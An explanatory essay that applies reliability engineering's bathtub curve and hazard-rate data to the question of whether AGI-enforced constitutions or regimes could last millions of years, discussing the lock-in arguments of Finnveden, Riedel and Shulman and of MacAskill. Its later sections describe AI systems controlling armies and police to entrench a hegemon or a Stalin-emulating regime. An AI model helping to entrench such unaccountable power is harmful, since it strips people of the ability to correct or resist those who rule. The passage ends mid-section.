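# The reliability bathtub curve and whether maintained AI systems can avoid wear-out

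## The bathtub curve and how often real equipment follows it

The bathtub curve is a graph from reliability engineering, the study of how and when things fail. It plots a product's risk of failure against its age. The risk starts high because some new units have defects, then drops and stays flat for a long time. Near the end it rises again as the surviving units wear out.

The right-hand end of the bathtub curve represents old age, or wear-out. People expect engines and hard drives to reach it, and they often talk about states and constitutions in the same way. An AI-enforced arrangement, meaning any constitution, treaty, regime or rule that AI systems interpret, carry out and defend, might be different. Software can be copied exactly, so whoever holds an intact copy can keep using it to repair damaged ones. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that such an arrangement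 could last for millions of years or longer. Whether constant repair could prevent wear-out depends on what wear-out means, which reliability engineers define exactly.

### Hazard rate and survival

The hazard rate, or failure rate, is the chance of failing per unit of time, given survival so far. The condition at the end matters. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a study that United Airlines carried out for the US Department of Defense, worked through an example from the engine of the Boeing 737. Of the engines that left the workshop, 69.2% ran for 1,000 flight hours without failing and 63.9% ran for 1,200. So 5.3% of all the engines failed in the 200 hours between. But 30.8% had already dropped out before those 200 hours began. For an engine that did reach 1,000 hours, the chance of failing in the next 200 was 5.3 divided by 69.2, or 7.7%. That is the hazard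 rate at this age, per 200 hours. (Strictly, the hazard rate is the value that the ratio, taken per hour, approaches as the interval shrinks to nothing.)

In engineering, an item ages when its hazard rate rises with time. Nowlan and Heap point out that this need not involve any visible physical change, so the definition applies to non-physical things such as treaties as well as to machines such as turbines.

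Write h(t) for the hazard rate at age t, and S(t) for the survival probability, the chance of still working at that age. During a short time dt the survivors lose a fraction h(t)dt of their number, so

dS/dt = −h(t) · S(t).

If everything works at the start, S(0) = 1, and the solution is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), with H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du.

The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up over time. For the 737 engine, 69.2% survival at 1,000 hours corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.37, and 63.9% survival at 1,200 hours corresponds to 0.45. Survival depends only on H(t), so one year at a hazard rate of 10% per year reduces it as much as a thousand years at 0.01% per year.

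### The three phases and their causes

The idea behind the curve's shape is that an item fails when some stress exceeds its resistance. Nowlan and Heap take this idea from a 1960 United Airlines report, which emphasized that both stress and resistance vary. For example, the load on a given model of pump changes from day to day, and two new pumps from the same production line differ in strength.

Infant mortality is the early phase, in which the hazard rate starts high and falls as defective items fail or are fixed. These items have low resistance to stress from the start because of flawed material, faulty assembly or damage in transit. Ordinary stresses are enough to break them, and the remaining population is sounder after each failure. In the random failure phase, the hazard rate is constant regardless of age. The remaining units can bear ordinary loads and fail only under a rare peak,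 such as a power surge. In the wear-out phase, resistance declines until ordinary stresses are enough to cause failure. NASA's *RCM Guide*, a maintenance manual for the agency's buildings and machinery, lists the usual mechanisms as abrasion, erosion, corrosion, and changes in the material such as fatigue and embrittlement.

Manufacturers can catch infant mortality before shipping through burn-in, which means running new units for a while, often hot or under heavy load, and discarding those that fail. Burn-in is worthwhile for the most advanced computer chips because designers can't yet rule out tiny defects in the silicon. It doesn't reduce random failures, and it only shortens the remaining life of a part that wears from the first hour.

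Engineers often describe all three phases with one formula, the Weibull distribution, in which

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ) and h(t) = (k/η) · (t/η)ᵏ⁻¹.

The scale parameter η is the age by which 63% of the items have failed. The shape parameter k determines which phase the distribution describes. The hazard rate falls when k is below 1, stays constant when k equals 1, and rises when k is above 1. *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a guide from the statistical software company Minitab, gives computer programs as an example of a falling rate, since errors are more likely soon after release than later. No single value of k produces a bathtub curve, so engineers add up several hazard rates, one for each kind of cause, which is valid as long as the causes act independently.

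The shape parameter makes a great difference over long times. The table takes three imaginary arrangements, all with η set to one million years.

| Shape k | Hazard rate | Surviving 100,000 years | Surviving 1 million years | Surviving 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| 1 | constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 3 | rises | 99.9% | 37% | practically none |

The arrangement that wears out looks by far the best of the three for the first hundred thousand years, so anyone who judged them by their early record would pick the wrong one.

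The row with k equal to 1 describes a system that never wears out, so its hazard rate stays constant. Suppose that rate is one in a million per year. After a million years the cumulative hazard is 1 and the survival probability is exp(−1), or 37%. After a billion years the cumulative hazard is 1,000 and the survival probability is less than 10^−400, even though a system that survived that long would face the same risk in its billionth year as in its first. To survive a million years with a probability of 99%, a system needs a constant hazard rate of −ln(0.99) divided by a million, which is about one in a hundred million per year. For a billion years, the rate must be about one in a hundred billion per year. A system therefore has to keep its constant hazard rate very low as well as avoid wear-out, and on very long timescales keeping the rate low may be the larger part of the task.

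### A curve for populations

A hazard rate that engineers estimate from field records describes a population of items and may not describe any single item in it. *Continuous mixtures with bathtub-shaped failure rates*, a mathematical paper, treats products as a mixture of a strong group and a weak one. It cites a classic result by Frank Proschan that if every item has a constant hazard rate but the rates differ between items, the rate for the whole population falls over time.

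The failure rate of a batch of chips can fall over time even if no chip becomes more reliable, because flawed chips tend to fail earlier and leave mostly sound ones. In a hypothetical batch, one chip in ten has a flaw. Flawed chips fail at a rate of 1 per year and sound ones at 0.01 per year, whatever their age. The batch's overall failure rate starts at 0.109 per year. After one year, most of the flawed chips have failed and the rate among the remaining chips is 0.049. After five years it is 0.011, close to the rate for sound chips.

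Mixing frail and robust units can also hide wear-out. A population's failure rate can fall even while every unit in it ages, because the frail units fail and drop out faster than the others decline. A flat or falling failure rate in field data is therefore weaker evidence against ageing than it seems.

This is a problem for anything that exists only once. A world constitution run by AI systems would have no similar systems from which to estimate a failure rate. A falling curve would then mean that, with each year the constitution survives, an observer should think it somewhat more likely that it was sound from the start. The curve would not show that the constitution was getting safer.

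### Aircraft parts

United Airlines had the data to check the curve. As it lengthened the intervals between overhauls, it plotted hazard rates against age for many kinds of component to make sure the longer intervals did no harm. Nowlan and Heap sorted the results into six patterns.

| Pattern | Hazard rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | high at first, then flat, then a pronounced rise (the bathtub) | 4% |
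| B | flat or slowly rising, then a pronounced rise | 2% |
| C | slow, steady rise with no identifiable wear-out age | 5% |
| D | low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | D, E and F together: 89% |
| E | constant at all ages | |
| F | high at first, then constant or very slowly rising | |

Only 4% of items followed the bathtub curve, which many engineers had taken to be typical, and 89% had no wear-out zone. Pattern F, which Nowlan and Heap thought particularly applicable to electronic equipment, seems to be the most common of the six. *Failure probability curves*, an article from a society of lubrication engineers (STLE), assigns 66–68% to infant mortality, 14–15% to a constant rate and 1–2% to wear-out. It also suggests that the bathtub is better understood as a sum of these simpler curves than as a separate pattern.

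The items that did wear out were mostly simple ones, such as tyres, brake pads, engine cylinders, compressor blades and the metal structure of the airframe. A simple part has one or a few ways of failing, so its failures tend to cluster around a particular age. Failures of a complex item are more spread out because it can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age. Nowlan and Heap followed 50 newly installed 737 engines, of which 29 passed 2,000 hours. The other 21 failed at an average age of 861 hours, but their failures did not cluster around that age. A fixed retirement age achieves little for complex equipment, and a scheduled overhaul often raised the failure rate by bringing back infant mortality.

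Even simple parts can wear out at widely different ages. NASA's guide shows the results of running thirty identical ball bearings to failure on test machines. All of them failed from fatigue, which is a form of wear-out, but their lives varied so much that no time-based replacement schedule would have worked.

The 89% figure gives only limited support to the idea that an AI-enforced arrangement could last forever, even though such an arrangement would surely count as complex. Nowlan and Heap measured age from manufacture, overhaul or repair, whichever came last, so their curves describe how equipment that mechanics kept restoring behaved between shop visits. The curves don't cover engines that nobody maintains, or ages that no engine in the fleet had reached.

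### Ships and submarines

Later studies repeated the exercise on aircraft (Broberg, Sweden, 1973), surface ships (US Navy, 1982) and submarines (SUBMEPP, the Navy office that plans submarine maintenance). According to SUBMEPP's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, the bathtub curve fitted only 3–4% of items in the United, Swedish and 1982 Navy studies. In SUBMEPP's own sample of 52 types of submarine component, it fitted only one, an electromechanical device with many valves. The device's electrical parts failed early and its valves failed late.

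The studies agree less well on wear-out. SUBMEPP reports that the share of items that failed at random after their early life was 89% at United and 92% in Sweden, but 77% in the surface ships and 71% in the submarines. In the submarine sample, 12% of the component types had an identifiable wear-out age, and another 17% grew steadily less reliable. SUBMEPP attributes part of the difference between ships and aircraft to saltwater corrosion. A hostile environment can evidently cause many items to have a failure rate that rises with age instead of staying flat.

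Infant mortality was also rarer at sea, where only 8% of the submarine components showed it. Navy crews test ships thoroughly before they join the fleet, and these trials act as a burn-in for the whole ship. The maintenance database starts after the trials, so it doesn't include the early failures.

In the submarine study, the failure pattern of one device depended on how the analysts measured age. A desurger, which damps pressure surges, contains a rubber bladder whose failure rate jumps at about 133 months. The jump was clear when the analysts reset the part's age to zero at every repair that renewed it. When they reset it only at scheduled overhauls, the device appeared to decline slowly and evenly, because unscheduled repairs had renewed some of the bladders between overhauls.

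A failure rate classed as "flat" can still be rising slowly. SUBMEPP classed a component as ageing only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points per year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. At that slope, a failure rate of 10% per year takes 33 years to reach 20%. This cut-off is sensible for a submarine but far too coarse for an arrangement that should last a million years. If such an arrangement started at the target above, a hazard rate of one in a hundred million per year, a rise in that rate of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ each year would double the cumulative hazard over a million years. That slope is about 150 billion times smaller than SUBMEPP's cut-off, and no field study could detect it. SUBMEPP also warns against projecting failure rates beyond the ages in the data.

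In *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003) argued on theoretical grounds that hardly any practical hazard rate is falling at age zero, and they urged great care in using the curve to justify burn-in. This would follow if even a flawed unit needs some time to fail, because no unit would then be at risk in the very first instant, and the population's rate would have to rise before it could fall. The objection matters to a factory manager considering burn-in, but it does not affect the case for wear-out.

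### Hard drives

The best public record of a single kind of device comes from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that has logged the hard drives in its data centres for 13 years. Its *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares failure rates by drive age in 2013, 2021 and mid-2025, when the company reported on 317,230 drives.

Backblaze's drive failure curve looked most like a bathtub in 2013, when it peaked at 13.73% per year at an age of three years and three months. In 2021 there were fewer early failures, and the peak was 14.24% at seven years and nine months. By 2025 the peak had dropped to 4.25% and moved to ten years and three months. Drives in their first year failed at about 1.3% per year, close to the 1.36% that Backblaze gives for its whole fleet in 2025. The drives now show almost no infant mortality, followed by a long stretch of random failure and a late rise.

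Better drives probably explain some of this, but the fleet has changed too. In its early years Backblaze bought many consumer drives and pulled them out of their casings, which can't have been good for them. Today it buys in bulk and sometimes retires drives that still work well, so those drives never add to the failure count at high ages. The late part of the curve, including the 2025 peak at more than ten years, is also based on few drives. *HDD reliability*, an academic analysis of the same records, notes that only a small share of the drives had been installed more than ten years earlier and limits its estimates to the short and medium term.

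The failure rate in the flat stretch is low by commercial standards. At 1.3% per year, 88% of drives survive a decade. If that rate held for a thousand years with no wear-out, about two drives in a million would be left.

### AI accelerators

Records of AI hardware bear more directly on the question, since an AI-enforced arrangement would have to run on similar hardware. Most of these records concern GPUs, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for failures in AI clusters, states that hardware failures typically follow the classic bathtub curve, with systematic faults at both ends and random ones in between, and that modern chips are becoming harder to test thoroughly during the early phase. Field data from 2025 and 2026 support the early phase of the curve fairly well, the middle phase only partly, and the late phase hardly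 at all.

*SIGMA* (2025), a report by Microsoft Research, covers accelerators so new that some of their faults did not yet have error codes. During initial deployment, a cluster of more than 1,600 of them had an average of 5.52 disruptions a day. Many training jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun, which suggested to the team that some machines had arrived with faults. Microsoft's engineers began testing every machine before giving it work, a form of burn-in, and automated the repairs. At first, the median large job ran for 2.67 hours between failures; within months, the best ones ran for over 79 hours. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% on a cluster of thousands of GPUs by addressing recurring faults. Both cases look like infant mortality, but they don't show how failure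 rates change with age alone, because the engineers were also changing the software, the tests and the choice of machines, and the records do not separate these effects from the ageing of the chips.

Clusters past this stage have reported similar failure rates. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or 0.22 per GPU per year. It also cites Meta's count for the training of its Llama 3 model, which was 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 0.17 per GPU per year. The two counts cover slightly different events, so the agreement may be partly luck. Microsoft's new accelerators had started at about 1.25 disruptions per year each, six or seven times as many. At the two lower rates, a single GPU fails about once every five years. But a training job needs all of its GPUs at once, so their hazard rates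 add up, and Meta's job stopped about every three hours.

The random-failure phase requires a constant failure rate, but the rate in real clusters can vary. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs of the older A100 type in which the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. Rates also differ between machines. At Lablup, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job, though some of these exclusions were precautions. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine that lost contact with a GPU twice within about a month and another that did so three times in ten months. The BlueLM engineers noticed that machines with a past failure were more likely to fail again even after repair, so they left them out of large training runs. These observations fit a mixture of strong and weak units better than a single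 constant failure rate.

Even a long study can show whether equipment follows the bathtub curve only if it sorts failures by age. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Reliability differed widely between components. The GPUs' memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of their hardware, and a newly introduced control processor was the weakest part. Each machine was available 99.5% of the time. These figures are averages over the whole period, and Delta's newest GPUs were still in early deployment, so the study cannot show where Delta was on the curve.

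For data on wear-out, we have to look to an older machine. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran with 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019, and Ostrouchov and colleagues published its failure records in 2020. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses these records to estimate how fast computing hardware depreciates. It reports that Titan's GPUs lasted around 2.8 years on average before failing, that some failed much earlier, and that replacements fitted in 2017 often lasted more than three years. From the average, it derives a failure rate of about 0.3 per year.

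That last step looks doubtful. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that reanalyses the Titan data, counts 19,319 GPUs after data cleaning, including replacements. Of these, 3,093 failed first through a memory error that the chip could not correct and 1,127 through the other main type of fault. The remaining 78% had no recorded failure. At a constant failure rate of 0.3 per year, only about 41% would have lasted even three years without failing. The 2.8 years is more likely the average age at failure of the units that failed, which Nowlan and Heap distinguished from the mean time between failures. In their sample of 737 engines, the average age at failure was 861 hours, while the mean time between failures was 3,622 hours. How long the Titan GPUs lasted also depended on their position in the cabinet, so part of what looks like an effect of age in such a record may be an effect of location.

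## Whether institutions show the three phases, and what AI enforcement would change

Engineers can plot an engine's hazard rate because they know when it left the workshop and when it stopped working. For a state or a constitution, both dates depend on how its beginning and end are defined. Researchers have drawn curves for several kinds of institution, and the curves differ partly because they counted different events as the end.

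### Parts, failures and repairs

An institution's parts are the people who hold its offices, the rules they follow, and the buildings, records, money and weapons they use. Repair means restoring or replacing one of these parts, as when voters replace a corrupt mayor or a parliament amends a tax law that nobody can apply. Failure is harder to define, because an institution can keep working even as it loses all its parts one after another.

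A state might keep its name, flag and borders for three hundred years while every office-holder dies or retires and successive parliaments replace every rule. Whether it failed depends on what defines the state. If its name does, it never failed. If the content of its rules does, it failed, though nobody could say on which day. If procedure does, it survived as long as each parliament changed the rules as the existing rules allowed.

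Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, use the procedural test. They call a change an amendment if its makers followed the existing constitution's amending procedure, and a replacement if they did not. By this test, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the founders ignored the Articles' amending procedure. The test usually gives the same result as comparing content. Across 92 features of the texts, constitutions after a year of amendments correlate with their earlier versions at 0.98, while replacements correlate with their predecessors at 0.53. But South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution through formal amendment, and Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

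The number of failures can depend heavily on what counts as one. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007, under what Elkins and colleagues describe as a consistently authoritarian pattern of rule. Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single constitution. Colombia therefore looks far more stable than the Dominican Republic if failure means replacing a constitution, but less stable if it means a change of regime.

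Whether an AI-enforced arrangement has failed depends on what its founders wanted to preserve. If they wanted to uphold a ban on certain weapons, the enforcers may change as long as the ban stays the same. If they wanted to keep decisions democratic, all the laws may change, provided that voters change them. A workable definition of failure is a change in a protected feature by a route that the founders did not allow. By this definition, an arrangement could replace every computer and AI system it runs on without failing. The three-hundred-year-old state failed only if it lost rules that its founders had meant to protect from its parliaments.

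The age of an institution also depends on definitions. In the submarine data, one part seemed to wear out suddenly or gradually depending on which repairs analysts counted as resetting its age to zero. Historians can likewise treat imperial China as 22 dynasties with separate lifespans or as one state that lasted more than 2,100 years.

### States

Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the population of a territory and take resources from that population by coercion. The dataset gives start and end dates for more than 440 states. An end can be a full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a change of dynasty after a coup.

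*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, the statistics of lifespans, to 324 premodern states from this dataset. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed level. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the team found the same pattern in a second database of 291 societies.

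This is ageing in the engineer's sense, but it differs from human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the study, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If the risk to a state had doubled at that pace for two centuries, it would have grown about a billionfold. Instead it levelled off, which is why a few states could last for millennia. The risk curve resembles pattern D in the aircraft data more than a bathtub.

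The curve shows no infant mortality, but the dataset would probably have missed it. The list includes only states whose authority did not rest on one ruler's charisma and that ruled continuously over more than a single city. Kemp also left out polities whose dates were too uncertain. A rebel kingdom that fell apart within five years would rarely meet these criteria, just as a ship that failed its sea trials never entered the US Navy's maintenance records.

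A mixture of frail and robust states can flatten such a curve. *Frailty or resilience?* discusses this problem for people who died in medieval London. Uncertain dates can also distort the curve. For example, Constantinople fell to Crusaders in 1204 and to the Turks in 1453, so the end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to either year. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that publishes the dataset, warns that many of its dates are uncertain.

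According to Kemp, an older study by Samuel Arbesman of 42 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 found instead that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer study's rise in risk over the first two centuries is probably real, because it rests on nearly eight times as many cases and a sample of 42 could easily be too small to show a moderate rise.

Why it happens is less clear. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. Conquests and droughts are the immediate causes of collapse, but Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, regards them as triggers that often work only if the society is already internally weak. This matches the engineers' model, in which failure occurs when stress exceeds a declining resistance. The Pueblo societies of what is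 now the south-western United States fit this model well. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time.

### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009 and found a roughly constant hazard rate of 6–7% per year. About half of the companies disappeared within ten years, whatever their age or line of business.

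Estimates of the half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending on the method. The lowest used only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study. It left out the survivors, an error that probably also made Titan's GPUs look so short-lived. Daepp and colleagues recognised the bias and preferred the higher estimates, which include companies still trading when the study ended.

In this study, a company counted as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. Many of the dead companies therefore continued as parts of other companies, with their staff and products. The hazard rate was roughly constant for mergers and for other deaths when each was measured separately, so mergers alone don't explain the flat curve.

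Scholars of organisations have proposed several ways that age could affect a firm's risk of failure. Some expect a "liability of newness", because young firms lack skills and connections. Others expect a "liability of adolescence", because a firm can live on its starting capital for a while before the risk rises. Old firms may face a "liability of senescence" from the rules and stale relationships they accumulate, or a "liability of obsolescence" if they have specialised and their markets change. Daepp and colleagues saw slightly fewer deaths in the first few years than a constant rate predicts, which fits adolescence. But they counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a database of listed companies. This excludes start-ups that failed before reaching the stock market, so the study provides little evidence about newness.

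The same constant rate can't hold for every company. At 10% per year, a round figure that Daepp and colleagues use for a projection, a company would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching its hundredth birthday. They mention Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm that dated from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. The chance of lasting those 1,428 years at the same rate would be about 10⁻⁶². Some companies evidently face a far lower hazard rate than others, and in such a mixture the overall rate should fall with age. Since it stays roughly flat, some individual companies may be ageing, which would raise their hazard rates and offset the fall.

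### Constitutions and regimes

Constitutions have the best records because their texts carry dates. The 2007 study covers 792 constitutional systems since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. According to the book's estimates, which Elkins quotes in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), the hazard rate rises to about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, then falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50.

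These figures don't quite fit together. If the rate had never gone above 27 per 1,000, about 60% of constitutions would have reached age 19. The curve may be smoothed or come from a statistical model. The number of peaks is also uncertain, since the 2007 draft had two, near ages 10 and 35. In both versions the risk declines by about age 50, but few constitutions are old enough to show what happens later. Sweden replaced one of these in 1974, after 165 years.

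Ginsburg told the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007) that "there is a lot of infant mortality". This is true in the everyday sense, since about 7% of constitutions die before their second birthday, but the 2007 survival figures hardly show the falling early hazard rate that engineers mean by the term. The loss rate is about 3.6% per year in the first two years, 3.9% from age 2 to 18, when half are gone, and 3.0% from age 18 to 50, when only 19% remain. Early deaths are more common in some regions than these worldwide averages suggest. In Latin America and Africa, 15% of constitutions died in their first year.

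The later decline has two possible explanations. Elkins and colleagues suggest that an old constitution "crystallizes" as people grow used to it and politics comes to depend on it. The other explanation is that weak constitutions fail early, leaving the stronger ones. Constitutions last an average of 32 years in Western Europe but only about 10 in Africa, so some are certainly more durable than others, and this selection probably accounts for part of the decline.

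Constitutions that were easier to repair by amendment tended to last longer in these data. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend. One that was a standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13% for one that was a standard deviation harder. Some of this gap follows from how death is defined, because a change that counts as an amendment in one country would count as a death in another. The rest arises because people who want a change, such as a president seeking a third term, can amend a flexible constitution but may have to abolish a rigid one. If the aim was to preserve the term limit, both constitutions failed.

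*Cliophysics* (Cherif and Barley, 2010) looked directly for a bathtub curve in the regimes of 48 African countries. It counted a shift on a scale from autocracy to democracy as a failure, and fitted a Weibull curve with an extra shape parameter to each country. Eleven countries had a bathtub curve and 27 had a single peak, though the counts vary slightly within the paper. A bathtub makes sense for a regime that first has to win over or defeat its opponents and much later loses its legitimacy. But few countries have changed regime often enough to estimate the curve's three parameters reliably, so the classification of individual countries is shaky.

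None of the large samples shows a full bathtub, and only the premodern states show clear ageing. All of them have a high hazard rate at every age. The rate for constitutions in middle age is 3% per year, which is three million times the rate of one in a hundred million per year that an arrangement needs for a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Preventing wear-out would close very little of that gap.

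### The argument for institutions that last millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could close it. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their paper, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes claims about what would be feasible and mostly leaves open whether anyone would do it. It has three premises:

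1. People could store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without losing information.
2. They could build AI systems that pursue those values, and keep them from drifting.
3. An institution run by such systems, once it dominated the world, could prevent others from disrupting it.

The premise about storage covers preserving minds as well as texts. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a technology that appeared long after their deaths. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and later generations could put new cases to a stored copy of it. They could also consult a stored emulation of a founder's brain, if that became possible. Keeping copies in many places, with error correction, would protect the stored minds against damage.

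Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the alignment problem, making AI systems pursue the intended goals, could be very difficult. They argue that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version, for AI of no more than about human ability. It could ban rival systems, so its own wouldn't have to be the fastest or cheapest, and its engineers could use slow and expensive methods to understand them. The systems' values would only have to be close enough to the founders'. The institution could counter later drift by supervising systems that had learned a lot and often resetting them to a tested state.

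The premise about disruption assumes an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". It would keep backups across the Earth, watch anyone who might threaten it, and stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. The main exceptions to this protection are alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

The argument depends on two effects on the bathtub curve. Lossless storage and stable goals would keep the institution's resistance to stress from declining, so it would not wear out. Dominance would keep the stresses on it rare and small, which would lower the flat part of the curve.

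Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are not equally sure of every step.

| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Values can be stored without loss | The argument seems solid |
| AI systems can be made to pursue the values and kept from drifting | Somewhat less certain; they know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot exclude every source of drift |
| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | The argument seems solid |
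| Stability for millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| Stability for a trillion years | More likely than not to be possible if aliens don't interfere; they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust |

Their confidence about millions of years depends on the unattractive option of a civilisation giving up all change, including economic growth and new technology, so that its AI systems would meet few situations that could shift their values. That option isn't available over billions of years, because an institution has to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Space travel would require technological progress and could lead to encounters with aliens.

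Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's percentages express their uncertainty about what probability of lasting a very well-informed observer would give an institution, so they are not hazard rates. A 50% chance that an institution is "very stable" means that it is equally likely to be of a kind that almost always lasts or of a kind that doesn't. A few years without trouble at the start would not show which kind it is.

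### The causes of instability that AI would remove

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that even if every past government has eventually fallen or changed, future ones might not, because past governments fell for particular reasons. They list four that AI could weaken or remove.

Foreign rivals have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Rivals can also unsettle a government without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and AI might help countries form one by enforcing a compromise between them.

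Succession is a weakness because each new leader may want something different. AI systems don't age, and backups would protect them from accidents and assassins. How much this matters is uncertain. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both claims can be true, because most dictators may lose power before they die of old age, while the deaths of the few who stay in power may still transform their countries' policies.

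Governments that no outsider could defeat can fall when their own supporters defect. A coup, for example, succeeds when soldiers join it or stand aside. If AI systems loyal to the institution's goal commanded the army and the police, they would not defect, and an uprising without their help would be far weaker than the forces against it.

New technology changes which values prevail. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This process would stop once people had invented everything important. It might stop earlier, because a dominant enough institution could adopt a new technology before any weaker group used it to catch up.

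Hazard rates add up, so removing one cause helps little while the others remain. Suppose each of the four causes contributes 1% per year and nothing else can go wrong. A government would then last 25 years on average. Removing the succession problem would raise that to 33 years, and removing three of the four causes would raise it to 100. Sandberg's estimate looks disappointing for AI rule because it reflects fixing only one cause. The case for extreme stability depends on removing all four, and then on the size of whatever risks remain.

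The list also leaves out most of what might make states age. It includes foreign invasion and coups, which are the sort of event that Kohler calls a trigger, but not inequality, environmental damage or growing complexity, which Scheffer and colleagues propose as reasons for the rising risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who say the list is not exhaustive, could answer that inequality brings down a government by angering people whose consent a dominant AI institution would not need. That answer doesn't work for complexity, which can make a system harder to change whoever runs it, as Robin Hanson argues about rot. The list does show that past instability is weak evidence about a very different kind of government, but not that such a government would have no weaknesses of its own.

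### An AGI-enforced constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill turns the argument into a concrete design in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He first assumes a global hegemon, which could be one dominant country or company, an alliance or a world government. The hegemon wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely, and it takes four steps:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
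2. It gives this AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police AI systems could obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal systems.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether the working systems, which keep learning, still hold to their goals.

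MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it, as happens today. The hegemon can replace the working AI systems and their computers, but it needs the stored original as the standard for repairing them. The ghosts would know nothing about the internet until somebody explained it, however, and the explanation could influence their answer. A reloaded AGI would have the same problem, which is part of the wider question of how AI systems change as they learn.

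The design would also change how constitutions work. Elkins and colleagues point out that a constitution, unlike an ordinary contract, has no outside guarantor to enforce it. A president who violates it faces consequences only if enough citizens or powerful people agree that it was a breach and resist together. Each of them would rather not resist alone, so the text helps mainly by giving them a shared standard for what counts as a breach. An AGI that controlled the police would be an outside guarantor and could act without waiting for collective resistance. This would remove a common cause of constitutional failure, which is leaders ignoring the rules and getting away with it. It would also remove the public's part in deciding which breaches are worth resisting, unless the constitution preserved that role.

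A hegemon is not strictly necessary. A single country could enforce its own constitution in this way, and the effect could be permanent if that country later became dominant or kept a share of world power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to uphold it. Each would need to verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty, which requires much better methods for reading an AI system's goals from its weights. MacAskill expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides, since they could avoid the waste of war or economic conflict.

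The same methods could preserve one person's rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to closely imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have no succession and no disloyal generals. Its protected feature would be Stalin's judgement, so a change of policy would count as a failure only if Stalin would have rejected it.

### Early failure of a new arrangement

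An arrangement that never wore out could still fail soon after its founding. It would begin with a design that nobody had used at full scale, and quite possibly with opponents who had tried to prevent it.

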